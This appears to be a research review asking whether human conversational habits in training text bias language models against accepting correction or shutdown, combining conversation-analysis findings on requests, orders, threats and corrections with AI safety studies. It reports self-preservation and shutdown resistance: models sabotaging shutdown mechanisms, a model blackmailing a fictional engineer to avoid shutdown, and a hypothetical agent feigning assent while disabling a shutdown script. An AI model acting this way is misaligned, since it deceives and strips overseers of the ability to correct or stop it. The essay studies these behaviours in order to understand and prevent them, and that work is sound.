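# Does the pragmatics of human conversation bias language models against accepting correction or shutdown?

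## The question, and the argument in four steps

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers turn these models into chat assistants, and into agents that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. The models learn from a large amount of human writing. The argument starts from the claim that people in this writing seldom simply accept a threat, a warning or an order, and instead ask why, give reasons, bargain or refuse. If models learn that habit along with grammar and general knowledge, they might be more likely to object or resist when someone corrects them or switches them off.

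Suppose an agent is converting ten thousand invoices to a new format. Halfway through, the operator writes, "Stop now, we are shutting you down." The agent could respond in many ways, from saying nothing to sabotaging the shutdown.

| Reply | What the operator sees | Does the work stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent stop | No more text and no more activity | Yes |
| "All right" | A word or two of assent | Yes |
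| Objecting but stopping | "This will leave the invoices in two formats, which I think is a mistake. I have stopped." | Yes |
| Asking to finish first | "Could I complete this batch? It needs four minutes." | Only if the agent pauses while it waits for an answer |
| Open refusal | "No. I will stop when the invoices are done." | No |
| Covert subversion | "All right", while the agent disables the shutdown script | No, and the operator does not know |

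The operator's message is a directive, an utterance meant to get someone to do something or stop doing it. A silent stop and a plain "All right" both count as bare acceptance, which means complying without objection, condition or explanation. Asking to finish first is a counter-proposal.

"All right" appears twice in the table, once where the system complies and once where it does not. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* draws the same distinction between words and behavior for a model that answers "Of course" when a user asks whether a shutdown is acceptable. Operators normally stop a program by pressing a reset button, without asking it, so the polite answer is weak evidence of what the system would do. Under the grading rules in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the judge looks at what a reply tries to do about the shutdown,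 so a sentimental farewell does not count as resistance, but an attempt at delay does, however deferential its tone. A model can also argue against shutdown without refusing it. For *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on replies that defended the system's continued operation. A judge gave one of the resulting conversations 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model had neither refused nor deceived anyone.

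### How a model comes to give one reply and not another

Next-token prediction is the basic operation. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a context c, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining, the first stage of learning, as practice in continuing documents such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. At each step the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty favours matching the frequencies in the data. If "All right" followed a certain kind of order 5 times in 100, and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty, −(0.05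 log q + 0.95 log(1 − q)), is smallest at q = 0.05. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost anyone's side of a conversation.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model so that helpful, accurate answers become more probable. For agents, they also set tasks and reward success. In the essay *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander expects this training to reinforce successful completion and penalise mistakes, which would give a model some tendency to finish what it has begun.

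An AI system is corrigible if it does not work against authorised people who try to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Developers want corrigibility because they expect to make mistakes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why an AI's goal might need changing after training: the developers specified it badly, the system generalised wrongly from its examples, or the developers' own preferences changed. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, ensures that any successor it builds also respects shutdown commands, and pursues its ordinary goal until someone tells it to shut down.

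By this standard, a corrigible system need not be silent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out how they should behave in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to adjust, retrain or shut it down, but lets Claude disagree through channels those overseers would endorse. Claude may therefore object as long as it stops, but covert subversion is clearly unacceptable. The counter-proposal is harder to classify. An honest request for four more minutes leaves the decision with the operator, but if every copy of a system makes such a request persuasively every time, people will press the button less often. The legitimacy of the person giving the order also matters. Anthropic withdraws the duty to support correction when, for example, someone has stolen the model.

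### The four premises

The argument that human conversation biases models against correction needs all four of these claims:

1. Bare acceptance of threats, warnings and instructions is rare in recorded text.
2. Pretrained models reproduce such proportions.
3. Post-training leaves some of the tendency in place.
4. The tendency shows when people correct models or tell them to stop.

A count could refute the claim that plain compliance rarely follows directives in recorded text. A researcher would collect directives from novels, forums, transcripts and manuals, and record what came next. If plain compliance followed a large share of them, the argument would fail at the start. The count would have to include compliance that a narrator reports without any speech ("she put the phone down"), since a model learns from narration too. It would also have to separate threats from everyday instructions,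 because rare compliance after threats would show little about how people respond to a request to change a font. There is already some reason to doubt the claim, since conversation analysts regard granting a request as the reply it is designed to get. Even if compliance is rare in text, it may be common in life, where a great deal of it goes unrecorded.

The penalty calculation above, which supports the second premise, holds only for a given context. Exact contexts hardly ever recur, so a model must generalise from similar ones, and its predictions depend on which ones it treats as similar. A pretrained model might treat the order to the invoice agent like a quarrel in a novel, or like a log of a well-run computer system. *Corrigibility, Self-Deletion, and Identical Strawberries* draws the opposite prediction from the same mechanism. An ideal next-token predictor would predict that a helpful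 assistant changes its behaviour when corrected, because helpful assistants do. Developers can exploit this even before any post-training. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful continuation probable. The second premise would be false if pretrained models, given matched openings, accepted directives markedly more often than the people in the corresponding text.

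There is better evidence that reply patterns can generalize once a model has learned them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, researchers trained models on single exchanges, then tested them in 36 scenarios of up to eight turns. Training on replies in which the system claimed a personal stake in continuing produced the strongest self-preservation. But the researchers chose their training replies for that quality, which makes them a much stronger training signal than a faint pattern scattered across billions of pages.

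What survives post-training depends partly on what post-training covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. They attribute the behaviour to gaps in the safety training of the time, which consisted mostly of chat without agentic tool use. Where such training has gaps, they argue, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. To change what the model fell back on, they trained it on documents about Claude's principles and stories of well-behaved AI systems. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, which supports their explanation, and in related experiments the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training directly against the bad behaviour, with about ten thousand examples of an assistant declining similar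 temptations, lowered the average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%.

These results make it plausible that dispositions from pretraining outlast post-training, but they do not show that conversational habit is one of them. Kutasov and colleagues suspect science fiction as the source, and blackmail is very different from asking "could I finish this first?" Post-training also seems to have changed much of how assistants phrase things. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models refuse users' requests, found that 90% of refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% on average opened with the kind of explanation people use to soften a refusal. A model that refused in the same proportions as people would hedge and explain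 more often. The third premise would be false if the rate of objection after post-training were unrelated to the rate before it, or if post-training itself had created the objections by rewarding finished tasks. Post-training can also push models the other way, toward sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user or yield to pressure even when the user is wrong.

Models do resist shutdown in some experiments, but the fourth premise also requires a link between that resistance and the conversational habit. Schlatter and colleagues, in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that a model complied fully once the instruction made clear that shutdown took precedence. If resistance changes with the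 unfinished task or the clarity of the order, but not when only the order's conversational form changes, the premise is false.

Even if all four steps are true, the conclusion could be modest. A habit copied from conversation would most naturally produce objections, reasons and counter-proposals, which are the middle rows of the table. For a model to disable a shutdown script, there would have to be some further cause.

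### What "bias" means, and against what

Bias here means a shift in the probability of a reply against a stated baseline:

bias(r) = P(r | model, situation) − P(r | baseline, situation)

"Bias" here does not imply prejudice or intent, and it has no definite meaning until we name the baseline the model is compared with. In an invented example, a model objects to 20 of every 100 orders to stop. If people in comparable written dialogues object to 60, the model is biased 40 points towards acceptance. If people in ordinary life, most of which is unrecorded, object to 10, the same model is biased 10 points against acceptance. Neither figure matters if the baseline is a developer's rule that the system should always stop, because a model may object every time and still stop every time.

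The best baseline for this question is a model trained in the same way on text in which plain compliance appears as often as it does in life. Any difference between the two models would then be due to the text they were trained on. Training this second model from scratch would be expensive. The document experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are roughly similar in design, since they changed what a model had read and then measured its behavior, but the added documents were about the character of AI systems, not how people respond to orders. Cheaper experiments compare a pretrained model with its post-trained version, or a model's response to an order to stop with its response to an order to switch to another file. Each of these tests only one step of the argument.

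### Where the argument comes from

The argument as a whole is a conjecture, and its parts come from separate sources. None of the closest published work contains all four premises. Marks and colleagues make claims close to the first two. They hold that a model learns to play many characters in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, and they name comfort with being turned off as a trait that fiction seldom shows. They give no count to support that observation, and it concerns what characters are like more than how people take turns in conversation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training a model to imitate what humans produce plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation, and that post-training on people's ratings makes the problem worse. Their claim about post-training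 is stronger than the third premise, which is only that post-training fails to remove the tendency.

The closest published argument is in Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They attribute a model's protests at shutdown to "the statistical weight of human survival discourse", in which pleading, justification and fear recur. They gave twelve models a shutdown statement alone, after a fictional history of reasoning, and after a reminder that the model has no self or goals, with ten trials per version. An automatic scorer checked the responses for emotional appeals, negotiation, protest and first-person justification. The fictional history increased such language in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder reduced it in most. The experiment is small, and the history added both length and content, so we can't tell which mattered. They also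 did not measure how often people in text plead or comply. Their result is equally consistent with the conjecture and with the models just following cues in the prompt.

An older explanation does not depend on human text. According to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off, and Turner and colleagues later gave mathematical support to a version of the idea. The two explanations make different predictions about small corrections. A system that protects its existence or its goal has no reason to object when someone tells it to use British spelling. One that has learned from human text how people respond to orders might object even to that, but it should object less in settings where people in the text simply comply, such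 as when a surgeon asks for a scalpel.

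## Preferred and dispreferred responses in conversation

Conversation analysts record ordinary talk, transcribe it down to the pauses and breaths, and look for regularities in how one turn leads to the next. One of their basic units is the adjacency pair, which consists of two linked turns, such as a request and a reply. The first turn leads people to expect a certain kind of second. *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses* (Emmendorfer and Holler, 2025) gives the example of an invitation to a party, which the other person may accept or decline. The invitation creates an expectation of acceptance, so people notice if none comes.

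*Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) describes the preferred response as the one the first turn is designed to elicit, which for a request or an offer is normally a yes. A dispreferred response blocks the action the first turn was designed to accomplish. "Preferred" and "dispreferred" do not refer to wishes, so if someone feels obliged to offer a guest the last chocolate but hopes the guest declines, acceptance is still the preferred response. The terms are also unrelated to the human ratings, often called preferences, that developers use in post-training.

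### An acceptance and a refusal

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reprints the standard illustration from the earlier literature, a telephone call in which Rose invites Bea twice. The first invitation is vague, to come and see her sometimes, and Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has quite finished. The second is for coffee that same morning. Bea can't come, and her refusal has several parts that her acceptance lacks.

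| Part of the refusal | What Bea says |
|---|---|
| Delay | A murmur and a breath |
| Preface | "Well" |
| Appreciation | "that's awfully sweet of you" |
| Softened refusal | "I don't think I can make it this morning" |
| Account | She is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone |

An account is a reason for not doing what the previous turn called for. Bea never says "no". Her first sound comes quickly, 151 milliseconds after Rose stops, but the murmur, the breath and the "well" delay the first word of her actual reply to 767 milliseconds.

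"Preferred" can suggest that a reply is more frequent, that speakers produce it without marking (no delay, preface, softening or account), or that people treat it as what ought to happen, so that anyone who replies otherwise owes an explanation. Conversation analysts mainly use the term in the third sense. Kendrick and Torreira draw on Heritage's 1984 book for the idea that ways of talking are biased towards solidarity, and on later work by Pomerantz and Heritage for the idea that preference is a norm people visibly act on. Frequency and marking are evidence for the norm, but neither always matches it.

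The marking of a response quite often doesn't match whether it accepts or refuses. Schegloff observed in 1988 that people can accept in the style of a refusal and refuse in the style of an acceptance. In one of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, a man proposes Sunday, and the woman he has phoned says yes, "as far as I know". In another, Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival, and she says "Oh no" almost at once, adding only after a pause that she is too tired. The socially expected response can also change. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy refuses emphatically, since accepting would suggest that she had done the favour for a reward. Schegloff allows in his 2007 textbook that whether an offer prefers acceptance may depend on what is offered and the situation.

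The wording of the first turn also affects which reply is preferred. In an exchange that Sacks and Pomerantz both discussed, one speaker asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds of silence, the same speaker asks "Nothing special?", and the other answers "No". This rewording made "no" the agreeable reply. A researcher could not measure resistance in text just by counting uses of "no", because an operator who asks "Do you mind if I stop you?" is also hoping for a "no".

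### How often people accept, and how quickly

Kendrick and Torreira went through 185 recorded telephone calls and analysed 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions. They counted a reply as preferred if it contained any acceptance, however hedged, and as dispreferred if it contained none. The dispreferred group therefore includes evasions and counter-proposals, such as when Mark suggests that Joanne call him on Saturday and she says she will probably call on Thursday. They then sorted the replies again by format.

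| | Unmarked format | Marked format |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 87 (44.6%) | 36 (18.5%) |
| Does not accept | 18 (9.2%) | 54 (27.7%) |

Acceptances made up 63% of the total, and unmarked acceptances were the most common of the four types. Not all 87 would count as bare acceptances, because the category includes warmer replies such as "What a good idea". Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that people seldom just agree.

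How a reply begins helps predict whether it is dispreferred. "Well" opened 21 of the 72 dispreferred replies (29.2%) and 6 of the 123 preferred ones (4.9%), so 78% of the replies that began with "well" were dispreferred. The figure was 67% for replies that began with "um" or "uh", 60% for those that began with an audible breath, and 21% for those with none of these openings.

Timing is a weaker sign of disagreement or refusal than the literature had suggested. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, put the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. Planning a word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so people must start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. Because the usual gap is so short, a long silence stands out. Levinson and Torreira cite a caller who asks whether someone will be in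 the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and then answers "Probably not" himself. Pomerantz had given four examples to support the general claim that disagreement comes late, all with gaps of 600 milliseconds or more. But when Kendrick and Torreira measured every case, the most common gap before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals.

The difference is in the slow replies. A quarter of the dispreferred replies began later than 700 milliseconds, compared with 8.9% of the preferred ones. These late replies included 18 that did not accept and 11 that did. Nine of the 11 late acceptances were qualified in some way, and two were plain. A long pause therefore predicts a hedged reply somewhat more reliably than it predicts a refusal. Listeners seem to use a similar threshold. In an experiment by Roberts and Francis that Kendrick and Torreira describe,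 people heard a speaker agree to a request after various gaps and rated how willing the speaker was. The ratings barely changed for gaps between 200 and 700 milliseconds, then dropped between 700 and 800.

People also show reluctance with their faces. In *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response*, Pekarek Doehler, Polak-Yitzhaki and colleagues (2021) studied speakers of Czech, French, Hebrew, Mandarin and Romanian who opened a reply with a reduced "I don't know", close to the English "dunno". In the Czech recordings, 43 of 47 such openings led into a dispreferred reply, and in 39 of those the speaker looked away. To test whether observers pick up such cues, Emmendorfer and Holler showed 77 Dutch speakers short animated dialogues that stopped just before the reply. Viewers typically predicted "definitely yes" if the character about to answer smiled, and "probably no" if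 she wrinkled her nose. They also expected a less positive reply when her eyes were averted than when her gaze was straight. Most written dialogue leaves out pauses, breaths and glances, so a model trained on text learns how people word reluctance but little about the other ways they show it.

Bögels and colleagues measured brain responses to test whether listeners expect a yes. They took 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from recorded Dutch telephone calls and spliced in either "ja" or "nee" after a gap of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. They played the results to 32 listeners and used scalp electrodes to record the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word fits its context less well. "No" produced a larger N400 than "yes" after the short gap, but there was no difference after the long gap, so the longer silence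 alone was enough to make a refusal less surprising.

The researchers had thought that "yes" might become surprising after a one-second gap, since late replies in conversation are more often refusals, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that a general bias towards agreeable replies may have offset the effect of the delay. "No" also produced a later brain response towards the front of the head after both gaps, which they interpret as extra effort to process a socially awkward reply. That interpretation is less secure, because "ja" is at least five times as common as "nee" in the Dutch recordings and the experiment used a bare "no", without the softening and reasons that normally come with one. The listeners were also overhearing strangers and had no stake in the answer.

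### Small requests in eight languages

People on the telephone can comply with a request only in words or by promising to do something later, so studying what people do when they can act immediately requires video. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) used about 41 hours of video recorded in homes and villages among speakers of Cha'palaa (Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (northern Australia), Polish, Russian and Siwu (Ghana). The recordings show 363 people cooking, eating, doing housework and talking. The researchers identified 1,100 events, about one every two and a quarter minutes, in which someone sought or visibly needed immediate help, such as getting a knife from across the kitchen or reaching a light switch.

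They classed the response as complying if the person did what was wanted, rejecting if the person signalled that they would not or could not, and ignoring if they did neither. The final outcomes included 752 compliances, 90 rejections and 108 cases of ignoring. Compliance made up 79% of these 950 outcomes and was more than eight times as common as rejection. The other 150 events include 64 that ended some other way, such as the job passing to a third person. Counting all 150 as failures would lower compliance to 68%.

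Relatives were no more compliant than friends and neighbours, and the rate of rejection did not differ significantly between languages. But the odds of ignoring a request were about three times higher than average among Murrinhpatha speakers. One of the researchers, Joe Blythe, speculates that ignoring may be a customary way of dealing with persistent demands for goods and services.

In most of the languages, people usually complied without speaking, for example by just passing the knife. Of the 75 rejections that the researchers could code for speech, all but two were spoken. The odds of a spoken response were 2.54 times the cross-language average in English and 1.86 times in Italian, and spoken compliance accounted for the difference. These figures compare odds, not percentages. If, hypothetically, a third of responses were spoken on average, the odds would be 1 to 2, and multiplying them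 by 2.54 would give 1.27 to 1, or 56%.

Rossi and colleagues link the difference to how people ask. English and Italian speakers often use a question such as "Can you bring me a knife?", which invites a "sure" before the knife arrives. "Bring me a knife" calls only for passing the knife. In *Recruitment in English*, a chapter from the same project, Kendrick also found that people gave a spoken response to 69% of requests phrased as questions but only 52% of those phrased as statements, such as "I need to check the microphone". The proportion of spoken assent in a set of transcripts will therefore depend partly on how politely the speakers tend to ask.

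When people did refuse, they explained. The counts for each language are small, but the preference for giving a reason appears in all eight.

| Language | Reason only | "No" and a reason | Only "no" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha'palaa | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| English | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Italian | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Lao | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Murrinhpatha | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polish | 10 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
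| Russian | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Siwu | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 57 (63%) | 10 (11%) | 6 (7%) | 17 (19%) |

People typically refused by giving a reason, such as "I'm busy" or "There's too little left", and let the other person infer the answer. The "other" column includes an Italian speaker who told someone to get their own knife and a Cha'palaa speaker who pulled their hands away. People who complied hardly ever gave a reason. This contrast is the study's best evidence that preference is a social norm, because people normally explain themselves when they depart from what others expect of them.

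Counting only final outcomes omits failed first attempts. If someone has to ask twice before getting the knife, the event still counts as compliance. In Kendrick's English data, people did what was wanted in 71% of the attempts that closed a sequence, but in 62% of all attempts. Rejection was rare on either count, at 6.6% and 8.5%. Some of the other responses were delays. At a barbecue, Alison asks James, who is peeling carrots, to put that down for a minute and help her. He says, "Hold on, lemme just get done with this last piece," and gets up to help a few lines later. In another recording, a woman at her computer responds to a request for help with a projector by asking for two seconds. Both responses are counter-proposals of the same form as the invoice agent's request to complete its batch. Kendrick treats them as a practical way to handle two jobs at once, and in his analysis James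 has tacitly agreed to help from the start.

### A difficulty for the first premise

For ordinary requests, acceptance is preferred in all three senses: people do it more often, with less marking, and expect it of each other. The literature is full of replies that begin with "well", apologise and give reasons, but researchers study these replies because they depart from the usual pattern, so their prominence is not evidence that bare acceptance is rare. If acceptance is rare in text, the reason cannot be that it is dispreferred.

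The research does support a claim about the form of refusals. Of the 90 rejections that Rossi and colleagues recorded, 67 (74%) came with a reason. Those 67 are 7% of all 950 outcomes. A model that learned both proportions correctly would usually comply, and would usually explain itself when it refused. An argument that models learn a general inclination to object needs a further premise. For example, people might respond differently to orders, threats and corrections than to requests for a knife, or written accounts might leave out wordless compliance.

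The evidence is limited enough that the first possibility remains open. Rossi and colleagues chose informal gatherings of people who knew one another. They left out children, service encounters and meetings about work, and nobody in the recordings was a manager instructing staff. The person with the carrots was free to finish them, and the help that Alison wanted could wait. Almost everything people asked for took little effort or time. The samples for each language are modest, and when other members of the team recoded some of the English cases, they agreed on the type of response only 66% of the time. The researchers then tightened the definitions and coded that category again.

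## How people answer orders, warnings, threats, accusations and corrections

Friends who pass each other knives have little authority over one another. An operator who stops an agent is more like a parent telling a child to sit down. Much of the detailed research on orders and threats looks at family meals, where parents give many orders.

### Orders

Craven and Potter, in *Directives*, analysed 28 British family meals, most of them with children aged between three and eight. They distinguish a request, in which one person asks another to do something, from an order, in which one person tells another to do it. (They call orders "directives", a word that other researchers use for requests as well.)

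They describe the difference using two ideas from Curl and Drew's earlier work on requests. Entitlement is the right a speaker claims to have the thing done. Contingency is how far the speaker's wording allows for the other person being unable or unwilling to do it. Someone who says "I wonder if you could give me some advice" claims little entitlement and allows for a good deal of contingency. Someone who says "Can you move along a little bit, please" claims more entitlement, though the sentence is still formally a question about ability. Someone who says "Hold it with two hands" claims full entitlement and allows for no contingency.

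A request calls for acceptance, but the other person can decline it. When eight-year-old Daisy asks for more cheese, her mother says no, and Daisy grumbles but drops the matter. An order calls only for compliance, and it is worded so that neither "yes" nor "no" fits as an answer.

Children still refuse orders, and in these recordings a refusal usually brought a stronger order. Katherine puts a sock on the breakfast table, and her mother tells her to put it on her foot. Katherine says no, she will put it on later, when she goes out. Her mother answers, "No, don't leave socks on the table", and tells her more loudly to take it off the table, which Katherine does. Katherine's reply is a counter-proposal, much like the invoice agent's request to finish its batch, and her mother rejects it. Her mother gives a reason, that socks on the table are horrible and unhygienic, only after Katherine has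 removed the sock.

On another occasion the same mother first asks "can you move along", then gives an order when Katherine swings her legs into the way, and finally pushes the chair and moves the girl's leg herself. Craven and Potter treat this as the extreme case of entitlement, because it leaves Katherine almost no chance to comply or refuse. An operator who ends an agent's process after the agent has argued does much the same thing.

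In *Compliance, resistance and incipient compliance when responding to directives*, Kent studied replies to orders in 13 hours of meals from three families and another 26 hours from four more. She concludes that the preferred response to an order is to comply at once and say nothing. For example, when Emily is grimacing and waving her arms, her mother says "Enough", and Emily puts her arms down and sits normally. Kent did not count the replies, but she cites developmental studies in which immediate compliance was the most common response to parents' orders. If silent compliance is a complete response, anything a child says while complying is extra, and it often changes what the compliance means.

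Kent describes a response between complying and refusing, for which she uses Schegloff's term "incipient compliance". In his example, someone told to use a knife moved a fork from the right hand to the left, which freed the right hand for the knife, but did not pick the knife up. In Kent's recordings, Emily has an overfull mouth when her father says "Eat nicely, please". She puts down her cutlery, has a drink, says "Pardon me", straightens her plate, licks her thumb and starts eating again about 30 seconds after the order. Her parents watch in silence until she has taken a mouthful, then turn to other things. Jessica, told to finish her soup, pulls up her sleeve, announces that she is thirsty, blows on a spoonful and takes a tiny sip.

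Kent interprets these preparations as holding off a second order, and by the time the child eats, it looks like her own decision. We can't tell from a video whether Emily was protecting her independence or just clearing her mouth. Either way, it is clear that she delayed and that her parents tolerated it because she seemed to be on her way to complying.

An agent that had learned this pattern might respond to "Stop" by saving its place, closing some files and writing a handover note while the conversion kept running. Some of that tidying would be useful, so the operator would need a fixed test of compliance, which here would be whether the conversion had stopped. Emily's parents used such a test when they waited for food to go into her mouth.

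The work on orders also complicates the argument about conversational bias. "Could you stop?" leaves room for a refusal and "Stop" does not, so a model that had learned how people respond to each should object less to the blunter wording. But the evidence comes from parents and young children, and Kent leaves open whether adults respond to each other the same way. The refusals were also unusual. Katherine's "no" came early and without softening, unlike Bea's reply to the invitation to coffee, and Craven and Potter suspect the unequal relationship is the reason.

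### Warnings and threats

A warning and a threat both mention something bad that may happen. In *Threats*, Hepburn and Potter distinguish them by who would cause it. Deena, who is paying for her daughter's wedding, warns Mark, who also has a daughter, that a wedding "does make a hole in your pocket". She won't cause his expense and isn't trying to prevent a wedding, and her warning helps him prepare. In a threat, the speaker would cause the harm and uses the prospect of it to change what the other person does. The basic form is "if you do this, or fail to do that, I will do something you won't like".

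Speakers' own labels don't reliably distinguish warnings from threats. Katherine's mother says "'s your warning now" before telling her that more whingeing and whining will get her sent to the bottom step, the family's place of punishment. Hepburn and Potter class this as a threat because the mother would do the sending, and they suggest that the word "warning" softens her part in it. "There'll be no pudding" doesn't mention her, although everyone at the table knows that she decides whether there is any.

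Hepburn and Potter found 15 clear threats in 16 meals recorded by one family with daughters aged three and five. They found none in a collection of more than seventy British telephone calls. To make a credible threat, a speaker needs the power to carry it out, which a parent has over a small child but callers seldom have over each other. So the evidence on how people answer threats is narrow, and the examples all come from one mother and two girls.

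The girls sometimes complied with a threat and sometimes defied it. When three-year-old Anna was told she would get no pudding unless she ate her dinner, she spat her mouthful onto the plate, and she got no pudding. Anna also acted as if a punishment were a treat. When her mother asked whether she would have to feed Anna like a baby, Anna said yes and made baby noises. Her mother then had to think of a worse consequence, which was that babies don't go to ballet, and Anna eventually picked up her spoon.

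The fourth kind of reply was to do just enough of what was asked. Anna has been edging her chair away from the table when her mother says, "If you want some pudding you sit still on your chair, don't you." Anna stops pushing her chair out but doesn't move it back in. She leans across for her drink and watches her mother while gulping it.

Hepburn and Potter note that conversation analysts have not established which reply to a threat is the preferred one. The argument about conversational bias includes the claim that people seldom just accept threats. This study neither confirms nor refutes that claim, because it doesn't report what proportion of threats people accept. It does give a reason to expect resistance, since someone who gives in to a threat can't present it as their own choice, while the pressure to comply makes defiance look strong.

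The definition also excludes many shutdown messages. "If you go on converting invoices, I will shut you down" is a threat, and "If you go on, the disk will fill up and the job will crash" is a warning. "Stop now, we are shutting you down" is neither, because the agent cannot avoid the shutdown by stopping. Psychologists often use "threat" more loosely, for any awareness that something bad may happen, and a message about an unavoidable shutdown is threatening in that sense. But the children were all replying to conditional threats, where obeying would have saved the pudding, so their replies are poor evidence about cases where obeying gains nothing.

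### Advice

Advice recommends a course of action but leaves the decision to the recipient. Heritage and Sefi (1992), in *Dilemmas of advice*, studied British health visitors, the community nurses who call on mothers with new babies. Ranzani (2024), in *“Doing being a good parent” in the pediatric clinic*, reports that the health visitors started 90% of the advice sequences. Mothers asked for advice only seven times, mostly by checking a plan they already had. Heritage and Sefi attribute this to a fear of seeming ignorant in front of someone officially qualified to judge them.

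Their chapter has become a standard reference for the observation that people often resist advice. They resist partly because accepting advice can imply that they know less than the adviser and may even be at fault. Shaw and Hepburn, in *Managing the Moral Implications of Advice in Informal Interaction*, found the same difficulty in telephone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters. The setting matters a good deal, though. People have less reason to resent advice they have asked for, and in the 23 Italian clinic visits that Ranzani recorded, parents had asked for 78 of the 145 pieces of advice (54%).

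Any measured rate of resistance also depends on what the researcher counts as resistance. Dionne, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2024), in *Resisting wh-questions in business coaching*, explain that some analysts count only actions such as refusing or disagreeing, while others include wider social and moral aspects. In their recordings of eleven coaching sessions, clients resisted questions by withdrawing from them, opposing them or steering them towards another subject. An agent that answers "Stop" by asking where to save the invoices might count as resisting under a broad definition and as cooperating under a narrow one.

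An operator who softens an order too much risks turning it into advice. If the operator says "It might be best to stop here", they are inviting the agent to weigh a suggestion, and an agent that replied with reasons for continuing would have understood the sentence correctly.

### Accusations

The expected reply to an accusation is opposition. Atkinson and Drew showed this in *Order in Court* (1979), a study of talk in courts and tribunals. Accused people who deny the charge do so promptly and without the hedging that goes with refusing an invitation, and others tend to hear silence as an admission. Denial is therefore the preferred response, in the sense that acceptance is the preferred response to a request. In a 2000 study of complaints in angry arguments, Dersley and Wootton distinguished denying the act ("I didn't do it") from admitting the act but denying fault, typically by justifying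 it.

Of these acts, accusations best support the argument. If a model has learned what usually follows "You have ruined these files", it has learned to contest the claim. People rarely just accept an accusation, and unwillingness to obey does not explain this, since an accusation on its own does not tell anyone to do anything.

Accusations often come inside orders. Lucy is eating cereal with her fingers when her father says, "Don't pick at it, please. You need to eat it nicely." The order implies that she has not been eating nicely, and Lucy answers "I am" while letting the cereal fall back into the bowl. Kent treats her words as a challenge to her father's grounds for the order, but by dropping the cereal she starts to obey it. Lucy then picks up her spoon, but her father has begun talking about the weather, and she lifts the spoon out empty. She eats a mouthful a little later, when it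 no longer looks like a reply to him.

"You have been corrupting the invoices, so stop" has the same two parts, a claim about what the model did and an order. A model could deny the accusation and still stop at once, and if the denial were true, the operator would want to hear it. A rise in denials after accusations would support the claim that models copy patterns of reply, but it would not by itself be evidence that they resist being stopped.

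### Corrections

Developers usually use "correcting a model" to mean changing its behaviour or goals, while conversation analysts use "correction" to mean replacing an error in what someone has just said. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks argued in 1977 that conversation favours self-correction. Speakers get the first chance to fix their own mistakes, and often do so within the same sentence. A listener who notices a problem commonly waits a moment, then points to it ("Which month?") so that the speaker can fix it. Adults less often correct each other outright, and when they do, they are often tentative ("You mean March?"). The three researchers noted that adults correct children more freely.

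This preference concerns who makes the correction. People can still accept corrections from others, and Jefferson's later work shows that they sometimes do so without comment. In an example she published in 1987, a customer in a hardware shop describes the ridges on a pipe fitting as "wales". The salesman offers to look for one with wider "threads", and the customer says "threads" from then on. Nobody mentions the mistake. Jefferson called this embedded correction. The person corrected can also ignore the new word and keep using the old one. In an exposed correction, the speakers interrupt their conversation to deal with the error, and may apologise, explain or joke about it.

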